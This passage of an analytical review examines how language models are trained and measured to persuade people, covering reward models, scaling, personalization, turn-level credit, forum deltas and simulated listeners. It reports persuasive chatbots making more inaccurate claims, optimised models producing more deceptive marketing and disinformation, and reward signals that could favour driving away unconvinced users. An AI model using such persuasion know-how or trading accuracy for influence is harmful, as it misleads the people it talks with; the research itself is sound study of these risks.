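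So far the finding about claims has held up better. It appeared in Hackenburg and colleagues' data, collected between December 2024 and May 2025. It appeared again in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, which included human persuaders and ran its conversations from October 2025 to May 2026. But all the participants were in the UK, and 18 months is a shorter test than two election cycles. The campaign features were also broad categories that research assistants judged by eye. A model trained on the full text or video might find regularities that those categories miss.

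### How the ratings can mislead

The ratings may also be biased, for example if participants try to please the researchers. They rate the same statements before and after a persuasive chat in one sitting, so many of them can probably guess what the researchers hope to see. *AI out-persuades expert humans* addresses this concern by reporting that some of the effect remained five to ten months later, which is hard to explain by politeness alone. But most of the effect had disappeared by then, so it is unclear how much of the immediate shift was real.

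Politeness matters less when researchers compare two persuaders, because it cancels out if both attract the same amount. It matters more in training, because a chatbot that learns from these ratings earns the same reward for a polite answer as for a changed mind, and a friendlier chatbot may collect more polite answers.

Dropouts can also distort the comparison. If people who dislike a chatbot leave before the second rating, those who remain will look more persuaded than the full group would have. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, somewhat unevenly across conditions. The main results held when the researchers counted every dropout as someone whose opinion hadn't changed. In two of the four studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, fewer people dropped out of the AI and control conversations than out of the other conditions.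 The AI was still ahead in a worst-case calculation that discards extreme ratings from the group that kept a larger share of its participants.

Such checks are reassuring for large effects but less so for small ones. Suppose 3% of people abandon one version of a chatbot and nobody abandons the other, and those who left would have rated the issue 20 points lower than the rest. The first version's average is then 0.6 points too high. That hardly matters for an effect of 10 pp, but it is larger than the gain from personalization. During training, this bias would also reward a chatbot for driving away the people it couldn't convince, unless the developer counts dropouts as failures.

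Payment probably distorts the size of the effect most. Participants in these studies earn money for reading and replying, and researchers usually screen out careless ones. Hackenburg and colleagues turned away people who failed a short writing test, and Hewitt and colleagues excluded those who failed an attention check. The remaining participants are much more attentive than a voter at home with the television on.

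Hewitt and colleagues estimate, from earlier work on what television advertising costs per vote, that effects in the field are about a hundred times smaller than in their surveys. In the 2020 races below the presidency, a shift of 1.51 points in the survey would correspond to about 0.015 points from television advertising. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments and estimated that the average effect in general elections was zero.

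A developer could tolerate that shrinkage if every effect shrank by the same proportion, because training needs only the right ranking. Hewitt and colleagues assume proportional shrinkage in their simulations. The ranking would change if the version that works best on paid readers is one that other people stop reading. That seems quite likely for chatbots that persuade by packing long replies with factual claims.

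## What training on measured attitude change has achieved

Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%, while personalization and larger models mattered less. A survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), similarly reports that returns to size diminish in very large models and that post-training can let a small open-source model match a much larger one.

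For open-source models, the measurements support the common summary that scale adds little and targeted training adds a lot. They mostly don't support it for the leading commercial models, where the reward model added less than one percentage point. The largest gap between two similar models came from changes by OpenAI that nobody has shown to be aimed at persuasion.

### What a larger model adds

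To measure the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models with no special training in persuasion. They ranked the models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that pre-training took. The largest, xAI's Grok-3, took about 64,000 times as much compute as the smallest, a Qwen model with half a billion weights. Five of the 17 compute figures are outside estimates because the developers don't publish them.

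The researchers gave ten open-source models the same general training in conversation, so they differ mainly in size. The other seven came with their developers' own post-training.

| Models | Change in persuasive effect per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | +1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Ten with identical post-training | +1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Seven post-trained by their developers | +0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

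At 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute, each extra point of persuasion takes about 4.3 times as much compute. A model with ten times the compute of the leading models of spring 2025 would gain 1.59 pp on top of about 10.6, and one with a hundred times the compute would gain 3.19 pp. These projections assume the trend stays straight well beyond the data. A more flexible curve didn't predict the results significantly better than a straight line.

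The last row is weak evidence that model size has stopped mattering. Its interval runs from a clear loss to a gain as large as the open-source models showed, and the seven models were trained in different ways, so their results can't separate the effect of size from that of training. They do show that other factors can easily outweigh size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 11.76 pp, compared with 10.51 for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 for Grok-3, which are both probably much larger.

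Size seems to help even less when a model writes a single message. For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 US adults in April and May 2024. Each participant gave an opinion on one of ten policy issues. Some first read a message of 150 to 250 words by a model or a human researcher, and the control group read nothing. A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 pp. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the most capable models available, were not significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

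Their planned analysis found that persuasiveness rose by about 2.9 pp for each tenfold increase in weights (1.26 pp per natural-log unit). This looks steeper than the result for conversations, but the two studies measure size differently, and this one included a model with only 70 million weights. A curve that flattens at the top fitted the data better. It implies that a model with 3 trillion weights would be less than 1 pp more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion only 1.25 pp more.

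The single-message study also suggests why the curve flattens. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. Larger models may have been more persuasive mostly because they were better at meeting these basic requirements, and the best models already had full marks. The researchers added this analysis after planning the experiment, and the design can't establish cause.

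None of those 24 models was trained to persuade. The preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) put the ceiling for single messages at about 12 percentage points and noted that it could be higher for models trained to persuade.

### What the reward model added

Hackenburg and colleagues tested that idea in the second of the three conversation experiments. They took two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion weights, and gave each the reward model, imitation training, both or neither. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points.

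| Model | Neither | Imitation only | Reward model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

Averaged over both sizes, the reward model added 2.32 pp (interval 1.89 to 2.75). Imitation added 0.26 pp, which was not significant (−0.17 to 0.69). Combining the two gave no extra benefit.

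With the reward model, the small Llama became more persuasive than the large one without it, though the large one used about 50 times as much compute. The small model also did at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

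However, the system that matched GPT-4o combined the small Llama with a reward model that was itself a version of GPT-4o. It is not known whether a small reward model would choose as well.

The reward model helped commercial models much less. It made almost no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 pp) and added 0.80 pp in the third. These results may be consistent, since the second experiment had far fewer conversations with commercial models and its interval (−1.05 to 0.88 pp) includes the third experiment's result. The weighted average gain is 0.63 pp, compared with a baseline effect of 9.8 pp.

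One possible explanation is that the commercial models were already nearly as persuasive as anyone can be in a short conversation. If so, the most persuasive models should have gained least, but in the third experiment GPT-4.5 gained 1.27 pp and the March 2025 GPT-4o gained 0.98 pp, while the less persuasive August 2024 GPT-4o gained only 0.27 pp. However, the differences between these gains are small enough to be due to chance.

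The selection formula from the first section suggests a different cause. Dividing out its factor for the number of candidates leaves about 1.4 pp for the Llama models (2.32/1.63) and 0.4 pp for the commercial models in the third experiment (0.80/1.87). These figures don't estimate the gain from choosing a single reply, because a conversation involves several choices in a row, but they can still be compared. The commercial models' candidate replies left less than a third as much room for improvement through selection, even though the reward model had more of them to choose from.

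The reward model was trained on conversations with GPT-4o, so there is little reason to think it judged OpenAI's replies less accurately than Llama's. The likelier cause is that the candidate replies were nearly identical.

This is partly because every candidate reply in a given conversation followed the same instructions about how to persuade, so the reward model never chose between, for example, a story and a set of statistics. Hackenburg and colleagues regard their gains as a lower bound for this reason. Reinforcement learning could also train a model to give replies that it would otherwise rarely produce, which selection can't do. The experiments don't show how much reinforcement learning would add.

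### Why imitation gained so little

The noise in the labels may be enough to explain why imitation produced no clear gain.

With the spreads from the earlier example (2 points between conversations, 20 between listeners), a conversation's score correlates at only about 0.1 with its quality. If the 9,270 conversations used for imitation training were roughly the top sixth of those available, their scores would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Their true quality would average only 0.3 points above the mean (1.5 × 0.1 × 2). Most of the rest of their advantage would come from listeners who happened to be easy to persuade.

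So a model that copied these conversations perfectly would be about 0.3 pp better than the average conversation in the pool, which is close to the measured gain of 0.26 pp. The match is partly luck, since the 2-point figure was an assumption. Still, the calculation shows how little a model can learn from "successful" conversations when success depends mostly on the listener. The reward model was trained on equally noisy labels, but it could also learn from the failures.

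A smaller experiment found the reverse pattern. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) asked 835 US adults to rate their agreement with ten political statements before and after reading a short text about each. Texts from a model trained to imitate persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts from the same model before that training. Adding preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two arguments, increased the effect by only another 0.03 standard deviations.

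The second result is inconclusive. Each group had about 175 people, which gives d a standard error of about 0.11. Preference training could therefore have raised d by as much as 0.24, most of what imitation had achieved, or slightly lowered it. Dalmiere and colleagues say the result doesn't establish that the two models are equally persuasive. They add that both kinds of training used the same data, so the model may already have learned most of what was useful through imitation.

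The experiment also found that GPT-4's texts moved readers no more than a neutral text did (d = −0.01). This is hard to reconcile with the single-message study, where GPT-4 Turbo's messages were among the most persuasive, so the experiment may have missed other effects too. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their plan (publish it before collecting data), and the data violated an assumption of their planned analysis. The earlier result on imitation deserves more weight because it comes from about 19,000 conversations. The two experiments also differ in starting model, country and format, so imitation may help in some settings and not in others.

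### What the headline percentages compare

The 51% in the summary by Hackenburg and colleagues matches a single comparison, in which the small Llama's effect rose from 5.93 pp without the reward model to 8.97 pp with it. This 3.04-point gain was the largest from the reward model, and the small Llama also had the lowest starting point, which makes the percentage larger still. The 27% for prompting is the relative increase from a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible (8.34 pp) to an instruction to use facts and evidence (10.60 pp).

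The last column of the table puts the gains on a common scale by converting each one into the multiple of compute that would produce it. The multiple is 10^(gain / 1.59), where 1.59 is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

| Change | Gain | Relative to the starting effect | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, small Llama | 3.04 pp | 51% | 82-fold |
| Reward model, both Llamas | 2.32 pp | 32% | 29-fold |
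| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 pp | 6% | 2.5-fold |
| Imitation, both Llamas (not significant) | 0.26 pp | 3–4% | 1.5-fold |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 pp | 27% | 28-fold |
| March 2025 GPT-4o against August 2024 GPT-4o | 3.15 pp | 37% | 96-fold |

These equivalents are rough. The 29-fold figure could range from about 12-fold to nearly 150-fold, based on the ends of the interval for the effect of scale. The figure for commercial models is even less certain, because it relies on a trend that did not reliably hold among them. If a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.32 pp for those models, even a gain of 0.63 pp would equal the effect of a very large increase in compute.

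Under the pooled trend, though, the gain for the commercial models is small, equivalent to a 2.5-fold increase in compute. Reports from people in the industry suggest that OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, so the gain is less than half of that step on a log scale. A careful instruction can achieve at least as much at almost no cost. Telling a model to use facts increased persuasion about as much as the reward model did for the Llamas, without any labels. Measurement was still useful for showing that this instruction worked better than the other seven.

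The last row fits the common summary least well. OpenAI released both versions under the same name, and the researchers, assuming that both used the same amount of compute, attribute the difference to post-training. But OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, and nothing in the experiments shows that the changes were meant to make the model persuasive. The gap is therefore evidence that post-training matters, but not that training on attitude change does.

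Hackenburg and colleagues report this gap as 3.50 pp, more than the 3.19 pp predicted for a hundredfold increase in compute. That figure combines conversations with and without the reward model. Without the reward model, the gap is 3.15 pp, just under the prediction. The difference hardly matters in practice, but whether the gap is equivalent to "more than a hundredfold" increase depends on which conversations are included.

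### Facts as the main tool, and their accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues based most of the eight instructions on theories of persuasion. Telling the chatbot to listen at length before arguing, known as deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction by 1.53 percentage points, and telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse by 0.78 points. Storytelling made no difference. The researchers caution that these methods may work better for human persuaders, for instance if people feel that a chatbot has less empathy.

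Instructions that produced more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and the instruction to use facts produced the most. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight instructions the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all conditions in the experiments, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion, and for 75% among commercial models.

With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At the estimated 0.30 pp per claim, these would account for about 0.35 pp, or 15%, of the 2.32 pp gain. The rest must have come from the reward model choosing better claims, or replies that were better in other ways.

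The gain in persuasion per added claim also varied a lot. In one round of the first experiment, the instruction to use facts produced 6.4 more claims than the plain instruction and 2.65 pp more persuasion, or 0.41 pp per claim. In the third experiment, it produced 17.5 more claims and 2.81 pp more persuasion, or 0.16 pp per claim. Listeners probably can't absorb twenty claims as well as eight. The experiments varied the instructions, not the claims themselves, so the instruction to use facts may also have changed the length, tone or apparent confidence of the replies.

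Many of the claims were wrong. The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and they counted scores above 50 as accurate. By that measure, about 19% of the claims were inaccurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

The share of accurate claims fell in many of the conditions that made chatbots more persuasive. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. It was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version, which was much less persuasive. The reward model lowered accuracy only slightly by comparison, and imitation training raised the Llama models' accuracy by almost 5 points.

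Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims persuade better than true ones, because if they do, a system trained on attitude change could learn to lie. When told to use made-up information, the large Llama made more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive (−0.73 pp, not significant). Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. The errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly than the reason the chatbots persuaded people.

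This is mildly reassuring, since a reward for attitude change may not favour lies as such. But it doesn't penalize them either, and it favours a style in which they are common. Checking accuracy separately is slower and more expensive than asking people to rate their attitudes on a slider, although the researchers show that a model with web search can do much of the checking.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining the best model, instructions, personalization and post-training. They fitted a statistical model to predict how persuasive each combination would be, then measured the actual effect in the 500 conversations it ranked highest. The predictions used for this ranking were made without using data from those conversations. The effect was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.1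 pp, compared with 15.2 pp.

The 15.9-point estimate comes from only 500 conversations, so chance alone could put it off by about 1.5 points in either direction. The chatbots in these conversations made an average of 22.5 claims, four times the usual number, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

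## What the other person's replies reveal during a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on ratings that participants gave after a conversation had ended. By then a participant had usually sent about seven replies, any of which might have shown whether the chatbot was persuading them. If so, replies give a developer a signal within seconds, without a questionnaire. Jones and Bergen list agreement in conversation and user sentiment, alongside click-through rates, among the measures that could quickly improve a persuasive model.

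A chatbot can adapt to a person's replies during a conversation. If someone writes that they oppose a tax because their mother lives on a small pension, the next message can talk about pensioners. The model's weights stay the same, so what it learned doesn't carry over to the next person. To make the model better at persuading people it hasn't met, a developer has to train it, for example by collecting replies from many conversations and using them as evidence of what worked. If adapting to someone's replies doesn't make a chatbot more persuasive, those replies probably contain little worth training on.

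### Why a conversation persuades more than a message

Someone who reads a fixed message gives the chatbot nothing to adapt to, so comparing messages with conversations looks like a natural test of adaptation. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message without talking to the chatbot. GPT-4o moved people 2.94 pp further in conversation than with a message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 pp further. The researchers report these gains as 41% and 52%. (They put the effects of the messages alone at 6.1 and 6.9 pp, which would make the first gain 48%, so the 41% may rest on a different baseline.)

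The conversations also contained far more material. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and its conversations lasted about 6.5 turns, for a total of roughly 1,900 words. If GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 wrote replies of similar length, the people who talked with them read several times as much argument as those who saw only a message.

The later experiments suggest that the amount of material matters a lot. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, people replied to it about as often as before, so it had about as many chances to read them. But it persuaded them 4.2 pp less than the unrestricted AI did, and its lead over coached debaters vanished. The exchange itself may also add something, because the restricted AI wrote only about 330 words per conversation and roughly matched the debaters' 9.7 pp, well above the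 effect of the 200-word messages in the earlier experiments. This is only a hint, since the models and issues were different. A cleaner test would show some participants the messages that a chatbot had written for somebody else, which would keep the amount of material the same and remove the adaptation.

#### Knowing more about the person

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested personalization, or giving the system information about the person. In one version, the chatbot's instructions included the participant's first rating and their written reason for it. In others, the researchers trained models on conversations paired with this information and nine other details, such as age, party, trust in AI and how much the issue mattered to the participant. The reward model received the same details. Across all the methods, personalization added 0.43 pp (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5 pp effect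 without it, an increase of about 5%. No single method added more than 1 pp.

This is strong evidence that a profile of the listener does not make a chatbot much more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reading replies, because the chatbots without a profile could read them too. A participant who has just written down why they oppose a policy will often give the same reason in their first message, so the profile may only have given the chatbot that information about a turn earlier.

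The gain from personalization may also be small because the system had too little data to learn which arguments suit which people. Detecting that an argument works better on one half of the population than on the other takes about four times as many conversations as detecting an equally large difference between two arguments overall. More data would increase the gain in that case, but not if people mostly respond to the same arguments.

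#### Letting the model choose its approach

One of the eight instructions in these experiments described all the named strategies, from storytelling to moral appeals, and let the model use any of them or none. The facts instruction gained 2.29 pp over the plain one and the runner-up gained 1.37 pp (interval 0.92 to 1.81), so free choice did at least 0.9 pp worse than using facts with everyone. A model that read its listener well should have done best with free choice. Deep canvassing, which also relies on attending to the listener, did worse than the plain instruction.

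Adapting could still be useful, because nobody had trained these models on which strategy works for whom, so they were choosing without feedback. The advantage of facts may not be universal. Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with a combined sample of 19,145, and their findings on information-based prompts contrast with those of Hackenburg and colleagues. All these rankings are based on stated attitudes, and the best strategy for getting people to act could be different.

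### Turning one rating into many signals

Because the reward model forecasts the final shift from the dialogue so far, it offers a way to divide one change in rating among the replies behind it. Let h_t be the conversation up to and including turn t, and Δ the change in the person's rating by the end. The reward model estimates

V(h_t) = E[ Δ | h_t ]

which is the average change to expect from conversations that have gone this way so far. The credit for turn t is then the amount by which it raised the forecast:

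credit_t = V(h_t) − V(h_{t−1})

If the forecast is 8 points before the conversation, 10 after the first turn, 9 after the second and 13 after the third, the turns receive credits of +2, −1 and +4. The credits always add up to the difference between the last forecast and the first, so no part of the predicted change is counted twice.

The 56,283 conversations behind the reward model have seven turns each, so they contain nearly 400,000 points at which it could learn to make a forecast. These points provide much less information than 400,000 separate ratings would, because all seven points in a conversation share one rating. If that rating is high because the participant was easy to persuade, it is misleadingly high at all seven.

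The forecasts only partly solve the credit-assignment problem, which is working out which step in a sequence deserves the credit for a final result. A turn includes the person's reply, so the forecast rises when an agreeable person writes something agreeable, whatever the chatbot said. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this when choosing among 12 or 20 candidate replies, because all the candidates answered the same person at the same moment, so only the chatbot's message varied. The training data had no such comparisons, because each conversation contained only one chatbot reply at each point, and nobody knows how the same person would have responded to a different one.

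Delayed effects are even harder to measure. A question in the second turn may have no effect until the chatbot uses the answer in the fifth. The question gets credit in the forecast only if the reward model has already learned that such questions help later, which is difficult with such noisy labels. Directly testing a single reply that shifts ratings by half a point would take about 25,000 people for each version if ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points.

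The selection gain of 2.32 pp for the Llama models shows that the forecasts contained useful information, but that information may not have come from the participants' words. The reward model could have learned that dense, factual replies do well with nearly everyone and ignored what the participants wrote. Comparing it with a second reward model trained without the participants' messages would show how much those messages add.

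### How attitudes move from turn to turn

Researchers can ask people for their views at each turn instead of inferring how those views change. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had US participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before a conversation with GPT-5, after each of its messages, and at the end. GPT-5 always argued against each person's initial side, so everyone had at least half the scale to move across.

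An algorithm then sorted 84 of these conversations, all about whether social media makes people stupid, into two groups by the path the ratings took. People ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side in one group of 44 conversations, and about 44 points closer in the second group of 40. People in the second group moved early, then drifted part of the way back and settled.

The split into movers and non-movers is less certain than it sounds, because the researchers chose to have two groups and the algorithm would have produced two from almost any data. They acknowledge that the grouping mostly reflects how much people moved overall and that finer patterns need larger samples. The early movement is better supported, because other experiments found something similar using different measures. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants rated their acceptance at each of five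 turns. In the control condition, scores rose after the first turn but did not differ significantly between the third and fourth turns or between the fourth and fifth. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) followed longer conversations and measured the share of people who changed the strength or direction of their position at each turn. That share fell towards zero, and from turn 21 onwards most people's positions did not change.

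Early movement means a short conversation may give a developer most of what a long one would, but it also distorts the credit for each reply. If people shift most after whatever they hear first, opening messages will look much more persuasive than later ones that are equally good, so a fair comparison has to be between first messages. Some of the early shift is also later lost, so a system rewarded for the rating after its opening message would learn to make a strong first impression that partly wears off within minutes.

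Moore and colleagues point out that asking people for the same rating after each message, five or six times in all, can change their answers, and that people may settle on a number to seem consistent. This could partly explain why the second half of these paths is flat.

### Reading the outcome from the words

Ratings after each message still require a participant who agrees to answer questions. A company whose chatbot already talks with millions of people would rather estimate their attitudes from what they write. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, tried this with linear probes, which take little compute. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and outputs a probability. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, about 100 for each outcome, and applied them turn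 by turn to real conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. The real conversations averaged 20 turns, and the dataset recorded who decided to donate.

The probe best separated successful from unsuccessful conversations around turns 8 to 12, when people typically said whether they would donate. The greetings and scene-setting before then contained little useful signal, and accuracy fell again afterwards as the pair discussed practicalities and said goodbye. Asking the underlying model directly, without a probe, also worked best around those turns. So the probe mostly detected a decision the person had just announced, which is much easier than forecasting one. Its accuracy may also be inflated, because most of the original conversations were successful and the researchers had GPT-4.1 write additional failures. The probe may have partly relied on differences between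 human and machine writing.

Neither this experiment nor the one by Moore and colleagues measures how well a person's written replies predict their final attitude rating, which is what a developer would most want to know. Even a weak relationship could be useful. If a score based on replies correlates with the final rating at r, and a better argument raises both in proportion, a developer needs about 1/r² times as many conversations to learn as much from the replies as from the ratings. At a correlation of 0.3, that is 11 times as many. This would be expensive for a company that pays participants by the hour but would cost very little for one with millions of users.

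### Agreement as politeness

Politeness probably distorts written replies more than slider ratings, because participants address their replies to the persuader and their ratings to the researchers. Someone may write "that's a good point" just to be pleasant or to end an argument. In one of Jaipersaud and colleagues' examples, the probe's estimate of success drops sharply when a person plainly refuses to donate, then rises again near the end because the two are wishing each other a nice day.

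Social pressure can raise stated agreement without any new argument. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* added a second AI agent that played a person being persuaded. When that agent accepted the argument, participants' acceptance scores rose immediately. Some of them may have changed their minds, since people take cues from others, but a score collected at that moment can't distinguish conviction from going along with the group.

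Refusals seem more reliable than signs of agreement. Jaipersaud and colleagues also built probes for personality, and found that signs of low agreeableness or high neuroticism identified a large share of the failed conversations well before the end, with few false alarms. High agreeableness and low neuroticism were poor predictors of who would donate. They chose the cut-offs after looking at examples from the same dataset, so the result needs repeating. It is plausible, though, because being friendly takes little effort, while people rarely show irritation with a stranger unless they mean it. A developer could probably learn from replies what puts people off sooner than they could learn what convinces them.

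Measuring how much politeness inflates written agreement would require comparing what people write with what they report on a separate scale at the same moment. Moore and colleagues collected both after every message and published their data, so a first estimate would need no new participants, though it would be imprecise because the data cover a few hundred short conversations.

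## Debate forums and simulated listeners as stand-ins for live participants

Researchers recruited and paid participants for most measurements so far. A developer can avoid that expense by using records of old arguments in which people reported changing their minds, or by having a language model play the listener. Both methods produce labels quickly and at almost no cost, but it is much less clear how well either predicts a new argument's effect on a real person.

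### Deltas on r/ChangeMyView

Posters on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView award a delta (Δ) to replies that change their view. These deltas give researchers free labels of persuasion from the people who were persuaded. Chenhao Tan and colleagues built a research corpus from the forum in 2016. Others have since used it to predict which replies will earn a delta and to compare language models' arguments with human ones.

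Because several people reply to the same post, the forum lets researchers compare different replies to the same person, which is hard to do in a survey. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 2,262 posts from the corpus in which a direct reply had earned a delta. They matched each winning reply with a random reply to the same post that had earned none, which gave 3,016 pairs. Both replies in a pair addressed the same person on the same issue, so the differences between listeners that dominate single attitude ratings largely cancel out.

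In these pairs, longer replies won more often, and so did replies with links, confident wording or vocabulary that the post hadn't used. This fits the finding that chatbots persuade by making many claims, but it doesn't show that length or links change minds, because people who know a subject well probably write longer replies and also argue better.

The pairs can't replace a control group either. Someone who invites strangers to attack an opinion may already be wavering, and may give the delta to the first decent reply. Readers also vote comments up or down, and popular comments are easier to find. A good reply that arrives late or sits far down the page may go unread, so a missing delta doesn't always mean the argument was weak. Chen and colleagues also left out deltas that came only after some back-and-forth, so some replies that eventually worked may be labeled "unsuccessful". They acknowledge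 that this makes those labels noisier.

A poster awards the same delta for conceding one exception as for abandoning the whole position, so nobody can convert deltas into percentage points. The people who award deltas are also unusual. Chen and colleagues describe the forum's users as probably young, English-speaking and politically engaged. Unlike most voters or customers, these users have asked for an argument.

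The biggest limitation for training is that the records only have scores for replies already written. To score a new one, a developer has to train a reward model on old deltas or post the reply on the live forum, as researchers did in 2025 without telling its users. When OpenAI tested its models on posts from the forum, it instead had people rate how persuasive the models' replies were, alongside replies by forum users. This works for any new reply, but the raters were judging answers to someone else's opinion, so the score measures what people think is persuasive.

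Votes on debate.org have a similar problem, because members voting on each other's debates may reward the better performance or the side they already favoured. A dataset that Anthropic published in 2024 is closer to what a developer needs, because it includes readers' ratings of a disputed claim before and after they read arguments by people and by language models. Cheng and You (2025) report in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* that the researchers behind that dataset also found that a language model's scores for persuasiveness did not correlate well with people's. Cheng and You still trained a persuader against a language model.

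### Training against a simulated listener

A developer can reset a simulated listener but not a person. This lets the developer test a thousand arguments on the same listener, with the same starting opinion each time, without one argument affecting the response to the next.

In Cheng and You's set-up, the listener was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which they instructed to act as a rational judge. It rated its support for a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support). A smaller Llama with 3 billion weights then argued for the claim, either in one message or over three rounds, and the listener rated the claim again. The reward was

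r = v(a) − v̂(μ₀)

where a is the stance the listener ends with, v(a) is that stance's score, and v̂(μ₀) is the score implied by the listener's initial belief μ₀. Cheng and You applied reinforcement learning to the small model on about 2,700 claims, drawn from the Reddit forum, debate.org, Anthropic's dataset and a fourth collection. They kept the listener's weights fixed. Afterwards they tested the small model on two listeners that had played no part in training.

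| Listener | One message: before → after training | Three rounds: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (used in training) | −0.01 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 → 1.45 | 1.34 → 1.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 0.86 |

These are average gains in points on the 1-to-7 scale for one of the two training algorithms that Cheng and You tried. The other gave similar results. The gains carried over to both new listeners, so the small model had learned more than something that worked only on Llama. On a 0-to-100 scale, the three-round gains would be about 2.8, 5.5 and 1.0 points.

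The simulated listeners' responses differed from each other far more than training changed any one listener's response. One message from the untrained model moved Mistral by the equivalent of 20 points out of 100 and didn't move Llama at all. Real readers moved by about 6 points in the single-message study by Hackenburg and colleagues, so people seem to fall between these two listeners. A developer who had only the simulations couldn't know where between them people fall.

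Mistral's result looks odd under the theory behind the experiment. Cheng and You use Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory in which a persuader chooses what information to reveal to a rational listener. The listener's average belief after hearing the persuader must equal its belief beforehand (E[μ] = μ₀), so some messages can raise support only if others lower it. A listener that moves more than a point towards the persuader's side on average, over hundreds of claims, is probably not updating its beliefs this way. Cheng and You accept that language models only approximate rational listeners. People don't fit the theory very well either, since in experiments they move towards whichever side the chatbot argues.

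Cheng and You also asked 45 people to read 149 of the simulated conversations. These readers judged that the listener had moved in a reasonable direction 77% of the time after the first round and 85% after the third, which supports the claim that the listener behaves plausibly. But nobody tried to persuade the readers, and the persuader in these conversations was the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so these judgments are weak evidence of whether the trained model would persuade a person.

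### Sales, votes and likes from an artificial audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated audiences to train two open-source models, each with about 8 billion weights, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every text. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, each of whom commented on both versions and picked one. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the version that most characters picked. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

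El and Zou describe their results as a bargain in which success comes with dishonesty. They report 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. They had told all the models to stay faithful to the source.

The gains are differences in win rate, so "6.3% more sales" means the trained model's pitch beat the untrained model's in 56.3% of contests. The sales and election pairs also combine results from different systems, as the full figures show.

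| Task | Model and method | Win rate above 50% | Flagged texts, before → after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, imitation only | +6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | +5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | +4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections | Qwen, imitation only | +2.4 | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
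| Social media | Llama, text feedback | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

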